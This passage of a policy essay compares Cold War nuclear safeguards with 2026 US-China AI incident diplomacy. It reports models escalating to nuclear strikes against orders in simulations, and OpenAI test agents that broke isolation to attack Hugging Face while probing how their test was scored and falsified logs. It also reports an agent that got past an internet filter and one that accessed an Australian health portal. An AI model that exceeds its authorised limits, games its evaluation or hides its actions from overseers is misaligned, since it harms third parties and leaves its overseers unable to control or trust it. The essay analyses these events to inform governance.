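Unlike a warhead, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, can exceed its instructions. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five language models, including GPT-4, played national leaders in simulated crises. All of them escalated, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. A later study of 12 newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes against orders. These simulations show a kind of failure that the designers of nuclear safeguards never had to consider, but they are a poor guide to how often a real system would behave this way, and all the models tested are now old.

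Coded locks work on warheads partly because a warhead cannot look for a way around its lock or persuade an officer to reveal the code. An AI system might do both, so it would be much harder to restrain with an equivalent lock. Sharing such a lock with a rival could also be difficult. One study in Hatz's review found that cooperation on complex nuclear safety technology required a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

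Fujimoto and Benz go further and argue that no arms control agreement would be enforceable if such models helped make military decisions, because nobody can verify what a model will decide. This standard is too high, since INF inspectors counted missiles and never tried to verify what a Soviet or American leader would decide. The hotline is more vulnerable, because it is useful only if a government knows what its own side has done. An agent that acts without orders and conceals its actions could leave both governments unsure of what happened.

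AI could also reduce the time leaders have to make decisions. Removing the Pershing II missiles gave Soviet leaders longer to check a warning, but automated systems that react within seconds could remove that time again. One panellist at the February meeting said the slowness of human diplomacy can help calm a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country should want even its enemies to keep people in control of their weapons. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the Geneva statement of 1985, the agreement includes no way to verify compliance.

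### Limits first, or communication first

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, want AI researchers to help develop arms control for military AI. They claim that past agreements have "demonstrably" made war less likely, but the nuclear record cannot prove this. They concede that the timing for AI arms control "may not be now" and that the Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. Governments never agreed on a way to verify that treaty because biological research, like AI research, involves companies as well as states, relies on widespread skills, and can serve medicine or weapons.

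Limits on computing might be more acceptable if they covered only military systems. But defence contractors are reportedly building military tools with frontier models from commercial companies, so inspectors would struggle to tell military from civilian training. The INF Treaty avoided a similar difficulty by banning conventional missiles along with nuclear ones.

Some writers want broader limits. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both countries. Whether they are right depends on what each government believes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values a decisive lead at 10, mutual restraint at 0 and a catastrophe at −100, and thinks racing would cause a catastrophe with probability p and otherwise win the lead. If its rival holds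 back, racing has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 100p, which is better than restraint only if p is below about 9 percent. A government that puts the risk at 5 percent would race, while one that puts it at 20 percent would hold back, provided it was confident that its rival was doing the same.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not require trust. But Daley points out that a country expecting its lead to last has little reason to accept even monitoring, and that verification cannot create a common interest in restraint. So uncertainty about AI's danger hinders limits in a second way, because two governments can disagree about the size of the risk and both act rationally.

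Other specialists would begin with confidence-building measures. Lonergan argues that the planned American-Chinese talks and incident channel would not slow AI development, change the balance of power or provide enforcement, so people should judge them by whether they reduce misunderstanding. Her case rests on the two governments' shared interest, since both want the military advantages of AI but worry that AI systems could play a part in decisions about nuclear weapons. Elsewhere, in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) finds a great deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence.

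Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also warns against running the talks like an arms control negotiation. It rejects former White House official Chris McGuire's goal of agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. It argues that even agreeing on red lines for cyber operations, as analyst Paul Triolo has proposed, is too ambitious for the next stage.

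This modest approach is also open to doubt. Xiao argues that confidence-building on AI requires the two countries to move beyond the security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look threatening to the other. This is close to Gray's paradox, since the measures would need some of the trust they are meant to create. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* reports that the United States sent technical experts to an earlier round of talks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips.

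The choice between limits and communication depends partly on which danger matters most. A quick and honest message could help if an AI accident looks like an attack, but telling another government about a system that its own developers cannot control would do little to stop it. Limits on development address that second danger more directly, though they are the hardest to verify.

Critics who call the whole analogy misleading usually point out that AI is a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon is only a weapon. McNamara reports their concern that nuclear parallels distract people from designing something new. They have a strong case against copying the IAEA or setting a single ceiling for all AI. Their objection matters less for an incident notice, which requires only two governments, an event that one of them might misread, and a reliable way to explain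 it.

### What an AI incident notice would need

The 1988 agreement on missile launches is a useful model for the AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026, partly because it shows what would be harder this time.

| | Missile-launch notice | Possible AI incident notice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any planned launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | An AI system enters certain computers in the other country without permission |
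| Timing | At least 24 hours before the launch | As soon as possible after discovery |
| Contents | Planned date, launch area and impact area | What happened and where, whether it has stopped, and whether anyone ordered it |
| Sender | The government planning the launch | A government office that relies on a company's report |
| Independent check | Satellites and radars | Computer logs, which may be incomplete or false |

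The most difficult choice is which incidents should trigger a message. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo suggests unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's trigger would produce fewer messages, but someone would have to judge the harm before sending one, and Soviet officials said that misjudging the harm had delayed their report on Chernobyl. The launch agreement avoids this problem by covering every long-range missile launch, whether or not it looks threatening. An AI agreement could do something similar by listing the kinds of computer it covers, such as those in hospitals, power grids and military networks.

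The first message about an AI incident would have to be short, because little would be known. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes a proposal by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University for a military hotline on AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. An agreed form could offer those three choices and leave the details for later messages. The form would not need to reveal how the model works, which matters because Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides protect sensitive information. For misuse of AI systems, Brookings' *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* suggests sharing examples of prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour and the types of people responsible.

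A government cannot notify the other about an incident it does not know about. Triolo says that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to tell each other. The rules would need a deadline. If companies had 24 hours to report and officials took six more to check and translate the report, the other government might not hear until 30 hours after the company noticed the incident. That might be soon enough to explain a hospital shutdown, but not to stop an exchange of automated attacks. Sisson wants both leaders to be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems, which would require a faster channel than the one for routine reports.

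The closest AI equivalent of a launch notice is Daley's declaration of a large training run, because a company decides on the run in advance and planned events are easier to announce.

False notices would also be a greater problem than they are with missiles. One missile test is poor cover for a first strike, but a single intrusion into a computer network may do all the damage an attacker wants. A government could order the intrusion and then report it as an accident. The other side could not check that report with radar, and would have to rely on its own investigation and whatever logs the government chose to share.

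Even an honest message is no use if nobody answers. The political scientist Carla Freeman notes that Chinese officials refused American calls on the military hotline in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for a "habit of talking" before an emergency. Washington and Moscow built that habit through constant tests and routine notices. Regular tests and minor reports could build the same habit for AI, but only if Beijing gave its staff permission to answer.

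## How fast institutions have responded to AI so far

We can measure response times for AI the same way as for the nuclear institutions. Several warning events occurred in 2026. Companies responded within weeks, while lawmakers responded over years. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel, but it may not exist yet.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

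OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. On 26 August METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published an outside investigation. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. VOA reports that they also falsified logs to hide what they were doing.

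The attack was disclosed five days after it began, the likely culprit was identified after nine days, and an independent account was published after 46 days. The White House's advisers took more than six years to report fully on Able Archer, and their report stayed secret for another 25 years.

OpenAI also stopped some of its work. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked this second pause to the chatbot incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed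 American government websites over the summer. Reuters reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

A company can pause this quickly because it is giving orders only to its own people, as Bush and Gorbachev each did when they withdrew short-range weapons in 1991. The pause has the same weakness as those withdrawals, since outsiders have no agreed way to check it and OpenAI decides when it ends. The first pause also did not prevent the next failure, which came 23 days after the large training run restarted. Similarly, NORAD dealt with the training tape that caused the false alarm of 1979, then had another alarm seven months later because of a faulty chip.

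### The Australian Medicare case

The Hugging Face timetable makes institutions look faster than they are, partly because the victim disclosed the attack itself. On 18 June 2026, more than three weeks before that attack, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government health data portal connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The Australian government was told on 10 September, 84 days later. By then OpenAI had announced one training pause and published its report on the Hugging Face attack.

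Those 84 days include any time before OpenAI knew about the access and any time it then took to pass the news on. A legal deadline for reporting can shorten only the second period, so shortening the first requires better monitoring of what agents do.

Other disclosures were slow too. On 30 July Anthropic, another leading AI company, announced that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so the earliest took at least three months to become public.

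Because Australia and the United States are allies, a late report between them is mainly an embarrassment. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might have found the intrusion themselves and had to guess whether Washington had ordered it. American officials could not have explained it if the company had not yet told them.

### Five years to enforce a law

The European Union began much earlier, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, applied from August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties, including with fines, on 2 August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal. That was about as long as the wait for the risk reduction centers.

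As with the centers, the response time depends on the starting point. The original proposal hardly dealt with general-purpose models, and lawmakers wrote most of the rules for them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Counting from that release, the response time is three years and eight months.

Other parts of the Act are taking longer. Most of the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, were also due to apply in August 2026. A set of amendments known as the Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the original deadline. For some of these systems, the first binding duties will apply more than seven years after the Act was proposed. The delay gives companies and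 regulators more time to prepare, but it leaves people affected by these systems without these protections in the meantime.

American states have been faster. California's legislature took up a broad AI safety bill in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. A year later he signed a narrower law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, less than two years after the legislature took up the first bill. Large developers must now report certain safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law covers involve injury, death or catastrophic harm, so a security breach that only exposed data might not count. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

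The federal government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, 80 days after the Hugging Face attack began, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but NDTV Profit noted that nobody can enforce it in court. Like the 1991 nuclear initiatives, it was quick partly because it imposed no legal duty and needed no vote in Congress. It is weaker in one respect, because Bush and Gorbachev named the weapons they would withdraw, whereas an audit is useful only if the auditor has access and can publish its findings.

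### Geneva and Lima

At a summit in California in November 2023, American and Chinese leaders agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Lima statement was the first understanding between the two presidents on AI and nuclear weapons, and it came only a year after they decided to talk. Neither side had to give anything up, since neither had said it wanted to let a machine launch missiles. But the statement did not set up an office, message format or regular meeting, and the Geneva talks did not become a series.

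### The agreement of September 2026

The next attempt came during the eighth round of trade talks between China and the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides held their first AI dialogue there. It was the first under that arrangement, but not the first between the two governments. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the dialogue. The United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

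Putting AI into the trade talks spared Bessent and He Lifeng from having to build a new negotiating process, since they met regularly and had direct access to their presidents. But a quarrel over tariffs or computer chips could interrupt discussions about accidents. The 1972 naval agreement avoided this problem by leaving most of the work to naval officers.

Xi then visited Washington, and late on 25 September the White House released its account of the summit. According to the passages quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", and had agreed to create a channel for incidents. The White House used "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. China's foreign ministry used the usual term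 for the same decisions, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The United States and China disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Two days after Xi's return, a Chinese spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). This disagreement need not delay a simple incident notice, which neither side has to treat as a step toward anything larger. It would matter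 more if the talks moved on to common rules.

The September agreement left nearly all the practical questions open. Chinese officials involved in the talks blamed a lack of time and planned to take up specific problems in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue in November will discuss"), a Chinese social media commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天).

### The Shenzhen meeting

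On 10 November Bessent said that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies, he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides had also agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent did not say whether it was operating.

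Six days later the US Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power from data centres abroad that use advanced American chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The presidents still met on 19 November, for about an hour according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their separate three-way meeting with Putin produced the declaration on nuclear war.

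Bessent gave the fullest account of what Trump and Xi agreed on AI. In a television interview the next day, he said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account was more general. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

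If Bessent's description is accurate, the understanding goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Lima statement came from the summit itself, while the evidence for this understanding is mainly an interview with one participant. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the White House had not published its own account by 20 November. Bessent's wording also leaves much of the understanding's scope unclear. "Any" military decision would include an air defence system shooting down an incoming missile within seconds, while "major" actions might not. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that in late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

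### Whether the November round took place

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange has happened, partly because the September announcement did not specify who would take part. The Korea Times took it to mean the presidents' meeting. If so, the governments kept their deadline on 19 November. If it meant a working session of the new dialogue, the relevant session would be the next round, which United Daily News reported both sides had confirmed for 27 November.

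That date comes from a single newspaper, and there is no firm public confirmation that the session took place or produced anything. This matters because presidents can endorse an idea quickly but are unlikely to settle practical details, such as who answers a message overnight.

There is even less evidence that the incident channel works. Nobody has published an opening date, named the offices at each end or reported a test message. The channel may be in use without publicity, since much of what passes through the nuclear centers is also confidential. But Washington and Moscow announced the opening of those centers, and Trump and Xi would have had good reason at Shenzhen to announce a working channel. It probably does not operate yet.

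### What remains undefined

Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government has defined an incident. In written comments to the news agency AFP, carried by The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu gave three examples: a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, and a market crash. Each would concern a different part of the government. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments have not said what notice they would give each other.

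Melanie Sisson of Brookings suggested dividing incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The Hugging Face case shows why this is difficult. OpenAI could classify it as an accident because it knew about the test, but to Hugging Face it was an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asked how either side would assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

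The channel also needs staff, and the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that technical specialists could run it from existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. These specialists would understand the incidents better than diplomats, but might find it harder to reach a president or general quickly. The nuclear centers had a simpler task, because the Soviet one was inside the ministry that launched the missiles.

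Company reporting is the largest gap on the American side, because California's rules send reports to a state emergency office and the White House accord is voluntary. Yuyuan Tantian also asks what should happen to a government that fails to report. The 1988 missile agreement has lasted 38 years without a penalty, but an AI incident is easier to hide than a missile launch.

Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, argues that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. This could prevent some incidents instead of explaining them afterwards, but it would also involve competition between the two countries' companies. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, speaking to VOA, proposed a more modest start in which each government explains how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

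### Comparing delay with the pace of change

A delay matters more when the technology changes quickly. If a measure of capability doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) during a delay of L months.

One such measure is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete 50 percent of the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about seven months since 2019. More recent estimates are around four months. The UK government's AI Security Institute found 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires success 80 percent of the time.

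At four months per doubling, the five-year wait for the risk reduction centers would span 15 doublings (60 months / 4 months). The table shows how much this number depends on the doubling time, T.

| Delay | Length | Doublings if T = 3 months | If T = 4 months | If T = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack to agreement on a US-China channel | 76 days | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Medicare access to Australian government being told | 84 days | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
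| Cuban missile crisis to hotline | 10 months | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Geneva summit to risk reduction centers | 28 months | 9.3 | 7 | 4 |
| Senate proposal to risk reduction centers | 60 months | 20 | 15 | 8.6 |

Fifteen doublings would multiply the time horizon by about 33,000. With T at seven months the factor would be about 380, and with T at three months it would be about a million. None of these figures should be taken as a forecast. METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A 16-hour horizon doubled 15 times would equal more than 250 years of full-time work by one person, and it is unclear what completing such a task half the time would mean. The trend may also slow long before then, as the philosopher Toby Ord expects it to from 2027.

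Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into an index whose highest score has recently risen by about 14 points a year, rather than doubling at regular intervals. Five years at that rate would add about 70 points, compared with the gap of about 41 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Both measures imply that five years is a long delay for AI, but they don't yield a single estimate of how long.

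A model that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, because the risk also depends on who can use it, what systems it can reach and how well people supervise it. Defenders can use better models too. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can build a more capable system without exposing the public to all of the risk. But capability and risk are still related, because an agent that can work longer without help has more time to do something its operators did not intend.

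The calculation matters most for rules written in technical terms, which seven doublings could make obsolete. An agreement to report unauthorised access would still be useful if it came late, although incidents during the wait would have gone unexplained.

### Two readings of the 2026 response

The first response to AI was fast by Cold War standards. Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel 76 days after the Hugging Face attack began, although no disaster on the scale of Chernobyl had forced them to act. The hotline agreement came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Chernobyl conventions came five months after the explosion. OpenAI stopped valuable work within weeks, and the European Union had proposed a law before most people had used a chatbot.

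This reading may overstate the role of the July attack. The timing suggests the attack helped, and American officials proposed an alert system soon afterwards, but the two governments had been discussing AI on and off since 2023. We do not know whether they would have agreed on a channel without the attack.

A less favourable reading is that only the announcements were fast. The AI channel would have to be working by about 11 January 2027 to match the six months of the Chernobyl notification convention, or by about 11 May 2027 to match the ten months of the hotline. It is too early to call the channel slow, but the agreement to create it is not enough to call it fast. Presidents also announced the joint warning centre in Moscow, which never opened.

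The record looks worse if we count from when leaders first asked their officials to talk. Reagan and Gorbachev did so at Geneva in November 1985, and their risk reduction centers opened 28 months later. American and Chinese leaders agreed to talks on AI in November 2023, and 36 months later they had no channel known to be working. A change of American president and a long trade dispute explain part of the difference, but Reagan and Gorbachev also had serious quarrels, including one over SDI that broke up a summit.

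The second reading fits the diplomacy better. It fits less well with the laws in California and Europe, which have given officials real powers, or with OpenAI's pauses, which took effect immediately even though the company could reverse them. A successful exchange of test messages between named offices would be better evidence of progress on the channel than another statement by the two presidents.
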